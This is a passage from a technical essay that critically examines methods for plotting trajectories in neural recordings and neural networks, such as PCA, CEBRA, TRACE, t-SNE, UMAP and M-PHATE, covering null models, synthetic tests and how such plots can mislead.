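$$u^{\top}K\,u = \sum_t (u_{t+1}-u_t)^2$$

A simplified contrastive objective places successive moments close together and keeps the points spread out by requiring the outputs to have equal variance and be uncorrelated. Its best outputs are the smoothest eigenvectors of $K$, excluding the constant one, and these are the same cosines that PCA produces. CEBRA's loss spreads the points differently, so its curve would be similar but not identical.

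Even a linear encoder can map each point of a random walk to any output if the space has at least as many dimensions as the walk has points, because every step adds a new direction. The same holds for pure noise, in which successive points are unrelated. PCA would show pure noise as a shapeless cloud, but a flexible contrastive encoder could memorise the order of the points and place them along a curve.

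A good test is to apply the fitted embedding to fresh data from other passages. In 10,000 dimensions, the plane that holds 76% of the variance of one random walk would hold about 0.02% of the variance of a second, independent walk with the same kind of steps. A contrastive encoder fitted to the first walk would also fail to recover the time order of the second, since it would rely on directions in which the second hardly moves. Holding out random moments from the same passage is not enough, because each lies between two moments used to fit the encoder.

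Passing this test shows that the passages share a direction of change. The direction might still be something simple, such as vector length.

### Choosing a null model

The properties that a null model keeps determine what a comparison with it can establish.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Points in shuffled order | the cloud of points | all memory from one moment to the next |
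| Steps in shuffled order | both ends of the path, and the length and direction of each step | the order in which the steps occur |
| Matched random walk | the starting point, the step lengths and the accumulation | preferred directions and the end point |
| Random data with matched covariances | smoothness over time and correlations between dimensions | clusters, curved surfaces and a consistent direction of rotation |
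| Untrained network | the architecture and the inputs | everything the network learned |
| Word embeddings | how often words occur together | any effect of context |

Shuffling the order of the points is the most familiar null model and often the least useful. It leaves the PCA coordinates and variance shares unchanged. A reader of *the purposeful drunkard* suggested a permutation test that breaks the correlations in the data before repeating the PCA, which could be done by shuffling each dimension separately. For a random walk of 1,000 points, this would reduce the first component's share of the variance from 61% to well below 1%, so the test would wrongly identify the walk as meaningful structure. The test only rules out data in which each point is independent of earlier ones, which is already untrue of a residual stream by design.

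A fairer test shuffles the order of the layers' steps and adds them up again. If the arch survives, it doesn't depend on the order of the steps, and the plot doesn't support an account of early, middle and late stages. Shuffling keeps both ends of every path, however, so it can't test a claim that paths from different passages converge. A matched random walk can test this claim. Its steps have the observed lengths but random directions, and these paths tend to spread apart. Matching the lengths matters in Llama, where the steps grow in the last third of the model.

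**Matched covariances.** With many passages, a researcher can also generate artificial paths of the form

$$\tilde X = \bar X + A\,Z\,B^{\top}$$

where $\bar X$ repeats the overall average activation in every row and $Z$ contains independent random numbers from a bell curve. The matrix $A$ reproduces the pattern of covariance over time and $B$ the pattern across dimensions, with their scale set to match the total variance. These artificial paths are as smooth as the real ones and vary along the same directions, but across many passages they circle one way as often as the other. If the real paths rotate consistently in one direction, smoothness and correlated dimensions can't explain it. An arch proves nothing in this comparison, since the covariance over time is enough to produce one.

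An untrained network with random weights shows which shapes come from the architecture and the inputs alone. A shape that appears only after training reflects something the network learned, but that may be just a change in the size of the trajectory's steps. Matching the step lengths as well helps to distinguish such a change from other learned structure. Word embeddings are a better comparison for shapes that may come from language itself, because an untrained network has not learned any of the statistics that produce the circle of months.

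For any null model, the researcher has to repeat the whole analysis on each artificial dataset, including fitting the projection. Projecting artificial paths onto the plane fitted to the real data would make almost any real path look unusual, for the same reason that the second random walk shrinks to almost nothing in the plane fitted to the first.

Known reference points can help when no null model is suitable. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, cite the warnings of Shinn and of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein. They apply PCA to the outputs of transformers during training and project two known solutions to the task onto the same plane. They also measure the distances between the outputs and these solutions without the projection.

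## Experiments on data whose structure is known

Null models show what a method produces when the data has no meaningful structure. Researchers can also use simulated data to test whether the method recovers a structure that is present. They choose a structure, generate noisy, high-dimensional data that contains it, run the method and compare the result with the original.

### A sine wave hidden in 100 neurons

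Schneider and colleagues tested CEBRA on simulated neurons taken from Zhou and Wei (2020), who developed a competing method called pi-VAE. Each data point starts from a label $c$, a random number between 0 and $2\pi$. The label determines where the two latent variables $z$ are likely to fall:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(c), \Sigma(c)\big), \qquad \mu(c) = (c,\; 2\sin c), \qquad \Sigma(c) = \text{diag}\big(0.6 - 0.3|\sin c|,\; 0.3|\sin c|\big)$$

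The latents scatter around one period of a sine wave. A random curved map turns each pair of latents into firing rates for 100 neurons, and Poisson noise turns the rates into spike counts. The full dataset has 15,000 points.

To score an embedding, Schneider and colleagues fitted a linear map from its coordinates to the true latents and computed

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \hat z_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \bar z \rVert^2}$$

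where $\hat z_i$ is the fitted value and $\bar z$ is the average latent. A perfect fit scores 100%, and always guessing the average scores 0.

In 100 runs of each method, CEBRA scored higher than pi-VAE, autoLFADS, t-SNE and UMAP. The paper plots these scores but doesn't list their values. Its test statistic ($F = 251$, with 4 and 495 degrees of freedom) implies that differences between methods account for about two thirds of the variation among the 500 scores. When Schneider and colleagues replaced the Poisson noise with three other kinds, CEBRA again scored higher than pi-VAE and varied less from run to run.

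t-SNE and UMAP had only the spike counts to work with. CEBRA and pi-VAE also used the label during training, and the label gives away most of the answer. By the formula above, it accounts for about 89% of the variance in the first latent and 91% in the second, so an embedding made of nothing but $c$ and $\sin c$ would score about 90%. CEBRA still had to infer the label from the spikes, because its encoder receives only neural activity. But its lead over t-SNE and UMAP partly reflects the extra information, and the comparison with pi-VAE is fairer.

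The experiment also leaves CEBRA's time-only mode untested, because the 15,000 points have no time order. The lack of order also puts autoLFADS at a disadvantage, since it models activity as a dynamical system. The simulation of a rotating state by González Laiz and colleagues, described earlier, is a closer test of the time-only mode.

An embedding can score 100% on a linear fit and still have the wrong turning angles and step lengths, as the example of the bent path showed. A t-SNE plot could also keep every point next to its true neighbours but score poorly because it had curved the sheet they lie on.

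### Agreement between rats

Nobody knows the latents in real recordings, but the experimenters know where the animal was. Schneider and colleagues divided the rats' 1.6-metre track into 100 bins for each running direction and averaged each rat's embedded points in each bin. They then measured how well a linear map could convert one rat's averages into another's. CEBRA's embeddings agreed better across rats than those of the other methods.

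In this comparison CEBRA had three output dimensions and the other methods had two. Schneider and colleagues consider this fair because CEBRA's points lie on the surface of a sphere, which is two-dimensional. However, the linear fit still receives three coordinates. Each coordinate is determined by the other two, apart from its sign, but the relationship is nonlinear, so the third coordinate gives the linear fit a predictor that the two-dimensional embeddings lack. It is unclear how much this contributed to CEBRA's lead.

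Plots of embeddings can also look fairly different even when agreement is high. When Schneider and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.1 to 3.21, the embedding's appearance changed more than its consistency scores did.

### What the labels put into the map

Labels that guide the training also shape the plot, so finding them there is not a discovery. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of theory, where they write that CEBRA, when trained on the variable to be decoded, "identifies" that variable up to a linear map and a shift. Here the researcher's own labels replace the true latents in the earlier proofs. In their 2022 preprint, they add that the rule for drawing pairs need not be connected to the process that generated the data.

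If a researcher trained CEBRA on a language model's activations, with the number of reasoning steps left before the answer as the label, a smooth gradient on the plot would show that the activations contain information that predicts this number. That information might be only the token's position in the text.

In the monkey dataset, half the trials were active reaches by the animal, and half were passive movements in which a sudden push moved its arm. Schneider and colleagues trained a CEBRA embedding with hand position as the label and left out trial type. The active trials had a clear start and stop on the plot, whereas the passive ones formed a continuous path. Finding this difference is more informative than finding hand position, which was in the labels, but it isn't entirely independent of them. A reach and a push probably move the hand differently, so position may carry some information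 about trial type.

### Shuffled labels and held-out trials

Schneider and colleagues used shuffled labels to test decoding as well as the loss. They tried to decode the rat's position with a nearest-neighbour decoder, which finds the closest points on the map and averages their known positions. They report these results:

| Training labels | $R^2$ | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Position and direction | 73.35% | 5.8 cm |
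| The same labels, shuffled | −49.90% | 44.7 cm |

A negative $R^2$ means that the decoder did worse than always guessing the average. With shuffled labels, its squared error was about one and a half times as large. An error of 44.7 cm is also close to chance. If the rat spent equal time everywhere on the track, always guessing the middle would give a median error of 40 cm, and guessing at random would give 47 cm.

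The large difference makes it very unlikely that CEBRA creates a link between activity and position where none exists. But it gives less support to any particular plot. The published paper reports that the decoding used a three-dimensional embedding, while the preprint reports the same four numbers for a 32-dimensional one. If the preprint is right, most of the information could lie in dimensions that a plot leaves out.

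For the decoding tests, Schneider and colleagues divided each recording into round trips along the track and set some aside. But t-SNE, UMAP and time-only CEBRA built their embeddings from the whole recording, and only the decoder was tested on trips left out of its training. The results therefore don't show that a time-only map would place activity from a new trip correctly.

Mice watched a 30-second film ten times, and CEBRA's labels were visual features that an image model had computed from each frame. With nine showings used for training and model selection, a decoder identified the moment in the tenth to within a second more than 95% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. As another control, Schneider and colleagues put the features in a random order, the same one for every showing, and the decoder then performed poorly.

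A flexible encoder could in principle have learned the false order, because each frame always had the same wrong label. CEBRA probably failed to learn it because successive frames produce similar brain activity, which the shuffled labels required it to separate. This result may not apply to the shuffled-layer control described earlier, because a transformer's layers are much easier to tell apart than 900 frames of film.

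### Testing for a loop

Schneider and colleagues also tested a shape without relying on how it looked in a plot. They used persistent cohomology, a method from topology that counts the holes in a cloud of points. The method places a ball around every point and grows the balls. When the balls around a ring first touch, they enclose a hole, and when they grow large enough, they fill it. A hole that lasts through a wide range of ball sizes is probably a feature of the cloud rather than an accident of where the points fell.

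The result is three numbers, which count the separate pieces, the loops and the enclosed hollows. A ring has the numbers (1, 1, 0), and the surface of a sphere has (1, 0, 1). Schneider and colleagues trained 500 embeddings on shuffled labels and counted a hole only if it lasted longer than every hole in those embeddings. The embeddings of the rat data were rings at 3, 8 and 16 output dimensions, and those from shuffled labels were spheres.

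This test gives much stronger evidence than a ring spotted in a plot. When the embedding has more than three outputs, the test uses all of them, so it would not detect a loop that appears only because a projection makes two distant parts of a path overlap. In the label-guided embedding, though, the ring is partly a product of the labels, because position and direction already describe a circuit out along the track and back. The ring in the time-only version is more convincing because that version used neither label.

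The calculation still describes the embedding rather than the original recording. If the encoder brought the two ends of an open path together, the resulting loop would pass the test even though the neural activity had no loop. Computing the same numbers from the original activations would avoid this, but noise could then hide a real loop.

### Pairs made from repeated trials

*TRACE* (Schmors, Gonschorek and colleagues, 2025) forms positive pairs from many repeats of the same stimulus, without using time offsets or labels. It randomly splits the repeats into two halves, averages each half and treats the two averages as a positive pair. With ten repeats, there are 252 ways to choose the five that go into one half. Each point on the resulting map represents one neuron's response over time, whereas a point on a CEBRA map represents a population's activity at one moment. TRACE therefore can't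 show a trajectory, but its simulation shows why the choice of pairs matters.

The simulated data contain two types of neuron that behave identically for 25 seconds. For the next five seconds, one type responds at a level of 11 and the other at 9. Noise in a single trial has a standard deviation of 8 during the response and up to 60 before it. Each neuron has ten trials.

With a baseline noise of 38, one of the levels that Schmors and colleagues plotted, the effect on ordinary distances is easy to calculate. For two neurons of different types, averaged over ten trials, each second contributes these amounts to the expected squared distance, up to a common factor for the sampling rate:

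$$\underbrace{25 \times \tfrac{2 \cdot 38^2}{10}}_{\text{noise before the response}} + \underbrace{5 \times \tfrac{2 \cdot 8^2}{10}}_{\text{noise during the response}} + \underbrace{5 \times 2^2}_{\text{difference in type}} = 7220 + 64 + 20$$

The difference between the types makes up less than 0.3% of the total, so a neuron's nearest neighbours are almost as likely to be of the wrong type as of the right one. t-SNE and UMAP start from those neighbours, so changing their settings can do little to correct the error.

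The two halves of a TRACE pair share the neuron's response but have independent noise, so training the encoder to match them favors using the last five seconds and ignoring the rest. Schmors and colleagues report that TRACE separated the two types where the other methods were "drowning in noise".

The TRACE paper also applies the method to 71,021 nerve endings in the mouse brain that carry signals from the retina. It reports that TRACE represented biological properties, such as whether a cell responds to light switching on or off, better than other visualisation methods. The true structure of these data was not known in advance. The experimenters had manually divided the cells into four reference groups by their responses to moving bars, so the result shows agreement with their classification.

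The simulation also shows a problem with judging plots by full-dimensional metrics. One common measure ranks all pairs of points by distance and compares the ranking in the original space with that on the plot. Schmors and colleagues point out that this comparison relies on the original distances being meaningful. In the simulated data, a plot that reproduced those distances perfectly would mostly reproduce noise.

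A language model that runs without random sampling gives the same activations every time it reads the same text, so repeated runs can't serve as separate trials. A researcher could instead use several paraphrases of a passage, average the activations within each half of the set, and train an encoder to match the two averages. This training would favor embeddings that depend less on wording. The embeddings might then capture the passage's meaning, depending on how well the paraphrases preserved it and what else they had in common.

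### Accurate decoding from a distorted map

Benchmarks of neural data mostly measure how well a method decodes behaviour, and CEBRA did well on these at first. In 2023, Schneider and colleagues reported the best result to date on a benchmark for decoding hand velocity from a monkey's brain activity. They trained 48 models with 48 output dimensions each, then aligned and averaged the best 45 embeddings. The resulting embedding had too many dimensions to plot directly.

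Newer benchmarks compare CEBRA with a much wider range of methods. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from 139 mice, covering 276 brain regions. Models can train on 126 of the mice and are tested on the other 13. CEBRA is one of several baselines that learn from a single session, and it is tested only on decoding variables that include wheel speed, licking and the animal's choices. Other tests cover predicting neural activity and identifying the brain region a neuron came from.

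Andre and colleagues found that models trained on many animals did better than matched single-session baselines, but none did consistently well on all three kinds of test. They trained on the first 40% of each session's trials and tested on the last 40%, which is stricter than a random split because no test moment lies between two training moments.

Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, trained a single model on more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. The model can predict neural activity from a video, forecast future activity or decode behaviour, and it outperformed specialised methods on nearly all of the paper's tests. The paper cites CEBRA as an earlier method for relating activity to behaviour or stimuli. A researcher who wants the best possible decoder in 2026 would probably look first at large models of this kind, but these benchmarks don't measure how well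 a method maps activity in a few dimensions.

Decoding accuracy is a poor guide to the shape of a map because a nearest-neighbour decoder depends only on which points are close together. Suppose a rat visits five places on the track many times, and two maps give each place its own tight cluster on a line:

| True position | Coordinate on map A | Coordinate on map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 | 2 |
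| 40 cm | 1 | 0 |
| 80 cm | 2 | 4 |
| 120 cm | 3 | 1 |
| 160 cm | 4 | 3 |

Both maps allow perfect decoding, since every point's neighbours come from the same place. But a rat running steadily along the track would follow a straight path of 4 units on map A and a path of 11 units with three reversals on map B. The linear score from the synthetic experiment does reflect this difference, at 100% for map A and 9% for map B.

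The same problem affects decoders trained on a language model's activations. If a decoder can predict a passage's topic from an embedding, the embedding contains information about the topic. It doesn't follow that topics next to each other on the plot are similar in the model, or that a path between two topics passes through those drawn between them.

### Cluster sizes and gaps in t-SNE and UMAP

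Neighbour embeddings can be tested against a known answer without a simulation. The test data can be a cluster of 100 points, about 1 unit across, and a copy ten times as wide placed 1,000 units away. A faithful plot would show a large cluster and a small one.

Because t-SNE adjusts each $\sigma_i$ to the local spacing, it makes $\sigma_i$ ten times as large in the wide cluster, where all the distances are ten times as large. The factor cancels:

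$$\exp\left(-\frac{(10\,d)^2}{2(10\,\sigma)^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Both clusters therefore have the same table of probabilities, so drawing one larger than the other would not improve the objective. The size of the gap between them also has no effect on the objective, because the probabilities between clusters are practically zero at a distance of 1,000 units and would still be practically zero at 2,000.

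UMAP also loses the clusters' widths and the distance between them, but in a different way. With $k = 15$, all of a point's nearest neighbours belong to its own cluster, so the graph has no edges between the two clusters. Scaling a cluster changes $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ in proportion and leaves the weights unchanged, so the two pieces of the graph are identical.

If a network settles into a stable state, its activations should get closer together, so their path should end in a small, tight cluster. t-SNE and UMAP can give a tight cluster and a loose one the same width, so a plot made with either method can't show which parts of a trajectory have settled. The average distance between activations in the full space, measured at each step, would show this directly.

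Because t-SNE's objective barely depends on long distances, the final arrangement of the clusters depends heavily on where the points start. Schneider and colleagues therefore started t-SNE from the PCA coordinates instead of random ones, citing Kobak and Linderman's *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021). The PCA coordinates contain the gap between clusters, and runs from the same start agree better with each other. But the coordinates can also contain the arch that PCA produces from a random walk, and t-SNE may then keep that arch in its overall layout. Agreement between a PCA plot and a t-SNE plot that started from it is therefore weak evidence for the structure shown in either.

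Researchers also choose the settings, which affect how the plot looks. For the rat data, Schneider and colleagues searched UMAP's min-dist between 0.0001 and 0.99 and found that runs agreed best at 0.0001, which packs points most tightly, but they used 0.99 for an additional figure on the same rats. For t-SNE, they report that a perplexity of 10 was the most consistent, but they used 29 in that figure. Either choice may be reasonable, but tight clusters in one plot and an even spread in the other would reflect the setting as well as the neurons.

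Pooling data can create clusters too. Schneider and colleagues warn that small differences between animals, or in how the experimenters collected the data, can shift one animal's points away from another's on a t-SNE or UMAP plot. Similarly, language model prompts with different templates or lengths could form separate clusters even if the model processed their content the same way.

### Using distorted plots to explore

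The plots are still useful despite these distortions. Schmors and colleagues consider two-dimensional maps invaluable for exploring noisy recordings with thousands of neurons, and they use theirs to find recording artefacts and inspect outliers. The width of a cluster hardly matters for this work, because researchers only need the map to find groups of neurons whose raw responses are worth looking at.

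Schneider and colleagues set a higher standard, arguing that visualisation is useful only when it gives consistent results and reveals robust features. That is sensible for a figure that supports a conclusion, but it seems too strict for exploration, where an unstable plot can still reveal a real fault in the data.

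## Observations of networks during training

When the time index is the training step or the epoch (one pass through the training data), a plot shows how a network changes as it learns. Researchers have used such plots to study how networks forget old tasks, memorise their data or move from one solution to another.

### M-PHATE

Each point in an M-PHATE plot is one hidden unit at one epoch. Gigante and colleagues describe each unit by its outputs for a fixed sample of $p$ inputs, so a path shows how a single unit's responses change during training. Units from different layers can share a plot because they all have $p$ coordinates before the embedding.

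They first standardise each unit's $p$ outputs at each epoch, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Otherwise the bias, a constant that each unit adds to its output, would account for most of the variation. Differences in scale matter little because the next layer can undo them. After this step, the squared distance between units $i$ and $j$ at epoch $\tau$ depends only on the correlation $r_{ij}$ between their responses:

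$$\lVert T(\tau,i) - T(\tau,j) \rVert^2 = 2p\,(1 - r_{ij})$$

M-PHATE then builds a graph with two kinds of link. One kind joins different units within an epoch, and the other joins a unit to itself at different epochs:

$$K_{\text{within}}^{(\tau)}(i,j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert T(\tau,i) - T(\tau,j) \rVert^{\alpha}}{\sigma_{\tau,i}^{\alpha}}\right), \qquad K_{\text{across}}^{(i)}(\tau,\upsilon) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert T(\tau,i) - T(\upsilon,i) \rVert^{2}}{\epsilon^{2}}\right)$$

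The width $\sigma_{\tau,i}$ is the distance from the unit to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in that epoch, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the links weaken with distance. The width $\epsilon$ is the same for all units and epochs. All other pairs get a weight of zero, so two different units at different epochs have no direct link even if they respond identically. PHATE then embeds the combined graph.

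In the first example, a network with three layers of 64 units learned over 300 epochs to classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. This gives 57,600 points, one for each unit at each epoch, and the design allows links between fewer than 1% of the pairs of points.

### The continuity that the links impose

The links across epochs help keep each unit's points together on the plot. If the units' responses were fresh noise at every epoch, all the distances would be about equal, but each point would still be linked to its own unit at the 299 other epochs and to the 191 other units in its epoch. The plot would tend to group the points by unit even though their responses were unrelated, so a continuous strand is weak evidence that a unit kept the same role.

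The formulas do not use the order of the epochs, however, so shuffling the epochs would leave every link unchanged. If a strand runs in order from the first epoch to the last, it is because the unit's responses changed gradually, which would also happen if the weights drifted at random.

Gigante and colleagues compared M-PHATE with standard methods by counting how many of a point's ten nearest neighbours remained its neighbours on the plot. They counted separately for units in the same epoch and for the same unit at different epochs. They also measured how closely the speed of the plotted points followed the rate of change of the validation loss (the loss on data outside the training set). The last column below shows the score that random placement would give.

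| | M-PHATE | PHATE | t-SNE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours kept within an epoch | 26% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Neighbours kept across epochs | 95% | 47% | 96% | 3% |
| Correlation with change in loss | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0 |

The standard methods preserved neighbours within the same epoch no better than chance, probably because most of a point's nearest neighbours in the full dataset are the same unit at nearby epochs. M-PHATE did much better but still lost about three quarters of the same-epoch neighbours. A reader can follow one unit's path with some confidence, but two units with adjacent paths may not respond alike. The test also favours M-PHATE because it counts the same two kinds of neighbour that M-PHATE links.

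### Forgetting and memorising

Gigante and colleagues used M-PHATE to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They trained networks with two layers of 400 units on five tasks in sequence, each requiring the network to tell two digits apart. They compared three arrangements of the output layer and three training schemes. The schemes were two standard optimisers, Adagrad and Adam, and rehearsal, which used Adam and replayed examples from earlier tasks.

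In some of the plots, the structure collapsed when the task changed. To measure this, the units were grouped by their plotted positions before and after each change, and the two groupings were compared using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The table gives this index, with the final validation loss over all tasks in brackets.

| Output layer | Rehearsal | Adagrad | Adam |
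|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs for each task | 0.741 (0.047) | 0.772 (0.104) | 0.716 (0.042) |
| The same outputs for all tasks | 0.719 (0.709) | 0.768 (0.462) | 0.740 (1.062) |
| One output for each of ten digits | 0.614 (2.904) | 0.632 (1.884) | 0.466 (4.156) |

They report a strong negative correlation between the index and the loss. The paper prints it as 0.94, without a minus sign, but the nine pairs of averages give −0.95. The correlation comes almost entirely from the bottom row, which has the highest losses and the least stable groupings. Among the other six pairs it is only −0.12, and in the top row the order is reversed, with Adam having the least stable grouping and the lowest loss. The result supports a link between collapse and severe forgetting, but not the use of M-PHATE to rank networks that forget only a little.

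In the second study, on memorisation, Gigante and colleagues trained eight versions of a network with three layers of 128 units. One had no regularisation, which is a constraint added to discourage memorising, and five used different kinds. The other two learned from random labels or random pixels, which a network can only memorise. They measured memorisation as the gap between the validation loss and the training loss. The more a network memorised, the less its units spread out on the plot, with a rank correlation of −0.98. For eight networks without ties, that means the two rankings were exact opposites except for one adjacent pair.

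Their explanation is that a network that memorises has to react to tiny differences between images, so most units don't respond to any given image and end up looking alike. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had the opposite effect. They suggest that dropout makes units diverge because the units no longer all receive the same training signal.

The sizes of these spreads are hard to interpret because PHATE was fitted to each network separately, with the number of diffusion steps set automatically each time. When Gigante and colleagues repeated the experiment with training images as the sample, the dropout network's spread was 59 instead of 382, although the rank correlation was still −0.95. Measuring the average correlation between units' responses would test the same idea without a plot. Both studies are from 2019 and used small networks on digit images, so they provide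 little evidence about how large language models forget or memorise.

### Recurrent networks and a known bifurcation

A recurrent network produces a new activation at every time step of its input, so its activations follow a path within each epoch as well as across epochs. *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, by Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024), extends M-PHATE to cover both paths. Each point in MM-PHATE represents one unit at one time step in one epoch. The method links different units at the same time step and epoch, and links each unit to itself at all other time steps and epochs.

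To test the method on data with a known answer, Xie and colleagues simulated a Hopf bifurcation, a change in which a system that used to settle at a resting point begins to cycle. In terms of the distance $r$ from the centre and the angle $\theta$, their system follows

$$\dot r = \mu r - r^3, \qquad \dot\theta = 1$$

The radius $r$ shrinks to zero when $\mu$ is negative and settles at $\sqrt{\mu}$ when $\mu$ is positive, with the state still circling. Each "epoch" in the simulation is a short run with its own value of $\mu$, not a stage in training a network. Across epochs, $\mu$ stays at −1 for four simulated units and rises steadily from −1 to 2 for six others, which therefore reach the bifurcation at $\mu = 0$ a third of the way through.

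MM-PHATE placed the later epochs of the six changing units on a single kind of orbit, while PCA, t-SNE and UMAP drew loops that grew with $\mu$. Xie and colleagues count this in favour of MM-PHATE. But the cycle does grow with $\mu$, and MM-PHATE's standardisation removes differences in amplitude before embedding. The other methods received data that was centred but not standardised, so the comparison doesn't show how much MM-PHATE's graph contributed.

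They also ran a version labelled M-PHATE on only the last time step of each epoch. It showed smooth progress across epochs but almost inevitably missed the bifurcation, since one point per unit and epoch can't show whether the state circles within the epoch. The smoothness probably came from $\mu$ rising in small, equal steps. It can't have come from links across epochs, because the appendix describes this version as ordinary PHATE, which has no such links. A smooth path over training can therefore hide a complete change in how a system behaves within each run.

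Another control gave two groups of units the same underlying cycle but slightly bent the coordinates of one group. MM-PHATE kept the cycle recognisable in both groups but placed them apart. Groups of units that separate on such a plot may therefore still follow the same dynamics.

Xie and colleagues then trained a 20-unit LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, to identify the direction of a monkey's reach from its brain activity. They measured how widely the units spread on the plot at each time step. From about epoch 30 to epoch 50, the spread fell for early steps and rose for late ones. Three checks that did not use the plot also indicated that the late steps came to carry more information about the direction: linear classifiers trained on the hidden states, tests with part of the input masked, and estimates of the information the states share with the labels.

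This agreement is better evidence than the plot alone, although the plot influenced the classifier check. The boundary between early and late steps was set at step 350 because the spread curves diverged there. The MM-PHATE paper also acknowledges that the method encodes continuity across steps and epochs, and that its plots may be harder to interpret when training changes abruptly, for example after a restart.

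### Following inputs instead of units

A researcher studying an image classifier may care more about what happens to particular images than to particular units. *DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) plots each image's activation at successive epochs and colours the background by the class that the network would predict there. It trains one autoencoder per epoch. The decoder produces an activation for each position on the plot, and the classifier labels that activation. The coloured regions therefore show only the activations that the decoder can produce from two coordinates, which are a small part of the full activation space.

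To keep successive plots comparable, Yang and colleagues require an image's point to stay near its old position if the image keeps most of its nearest neighbours from one epoch to the next. This removes the random jumps that separate fits would cause, but also hides some real movement. For example, if all activations doubled in length, every image would keep its neighbours, so its point should stay where it was.

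The main example is adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. Over three iterations, accuracy on altered images rose from 51.3% to 68.8%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3% to 89.9%. The plots show one case of this trade-off that a researcher could examine further. They follow a cat image as it drifts into the region for dogs, along with the altered images around it.

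*Temporality Spatialization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a follow-up method, TimeVis, which links each image to its neighbours within an epoch and to itself in neighbouring epochs. Like M-PHATE, which links units in a similar way, TimeVis builds continuity between epochs into the plot.

### Trajectory PCA of a transformer's outputs

Carroll and colleagues studied small transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. Each input sequence contains 16 pairs $(x, y)$, where $y$ is a weighted sum of the eight numbers in $x$ plus noise. The weights are the same throughout a sequence, and the model predicts each $y$ from the pairs before it. During training, each sequence's weights come from a fixed set of $M$ possibilities, called tasks.

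A model can solve this in two ways. It can memorise the $M$ tasks and identify which one fits the examples, or it can use ridge regression, which also works for new tasks. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but this advantage shrinks as $M$ grows.

Their plots show outputs rather than activations. At each saved checkpoint, they fed the model 512 sequences and joined all its predictions, 16 per sequence, into one vector of 8,192 numbers. They saved 2,203 checkpoints for each of 24 models and ran a single PCA on all the vectors together. Outputs have the same meaning in every model, so the paths can be compared without aligning them first. However, two models with the same predictions would share a point even if they computed those predictions differently.

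When the number of tasks $M$ was between 16 and 128, the paths bent towards ridge regression and then turned away to the memorising solution. With 362 or more tasks, the models went to ridge regression and stayed there. The plot captures only 27.5% of the variance, and PCA would also produce this kind of bend from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues therefore warn that turning points in such plots are not necessarily meaningful and need independent support.

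They accept the bend as meaningful only because it agrees with the out-of-distribution loss, which is the error on sequences from new tasks. This loss is computed without projection, on different sequences from those used for the PCA. For the same intermediate values of $M$, it fell towards the loss of ridge regression and then rose again, as expected if a model first learns a general method and later stops using it. The turning points on the second component also occurred when the out-of-distribution loss was lowest, after about 2,600 steps for 16 tasks and 14,700 for 128.

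The shape of the curves depends on when the researchers save checkpoints. Carroll and colleagues combined evenly spaced checkpoints with others concentrated early in training. The curves looked similar when they used only the checkpoints concentrated early, but noticeably different when they used only the evenly spaced ones. Each checkpoint is a row in the PCA, so a period with more checkpoints has more influence on the axes. The out-of-distribution loss at a given step doesn't depend on which checkpoints are used.

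To explain why a model would learn the general method first, Carroll and colleagues used a result from Bayesian statistics, in which a simple but less accurate solution can be favoured when data are scarce and a complex, more accurate one when there are more data. They estimated complexity from how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from their trained values. As predicted, the memorising solution became more complex than ridge regression at around the number of tasks where the detour began, but its estimated complexity unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks. The theory also implies that every model trained on a finite number of tasks should eventually leave ridge regression, and they could not establish why those with many tasks had not done so after 150,000 steps.

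## Observations of language models from layer to layer

Once training ends, a language model's weights stay fixed, and the layer number can serve as the time index. Most researchers who follow texts through the layers have used PCA, UMAP or t-SNE, or measured the vectors directly, instead of training a contrastive encoder such as CEBRA.

### Lines of thought in GPT-2

Sarfati and colleagues cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens, many of which begin or end mid-sentence. They ran between 3,000 and 14,000 chunks through GPT-2 medium and followed the last token of each through all 24 layers. In a plot along the three leading directions of the final layer, 1,000 of these paths form a tight bundle around their average path.

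Sequences of random tokens follow a similar path, so the bundle doesn't depend on the text making sense. The bundling probably comes partly from shifts that each layer adds to every input. The chunks also have equal length, so GPT-2 adds the same position vector to the last token of each chunk. A linear classifier can still separate real text from random tokens at every layer. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a passage lies in how its path departs from the average. If so, the plot mostly shows what the passages have in common.

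Replacing all the trained weights with random ones made the paths straight and nearly parallel. Replacing only those in layers 13 to 24 made the paths stop at layer 12 and spread slightly around that point. The paths may have stopped because random starting weights are small, so this comparison changes the size of the steps as well as their direction.

"Lines of Thought in Large Language Models" describes the paths as lying on a "low-dimensional" curved surface, which here means about 256 dimensions. Keeping only that many dimensions changed the model's predictions by about 10% of the typical difference between predictions for unrelated texts. This is good evidence because it measures the effect on the output. The picture of the surface as a ribbon is much weaker evidence because it uses three of the 1,024 raw coordinates, and the paper itself says there is no reason for those axes to be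 meaningful.

### A stochastic equation and its fit

Sarfati and colleagues also propose a rule for predicting a position $\tau$ layers ahead:

$$x(t+\tau) = R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^{\top}x(t) + w(t,\tau)$$

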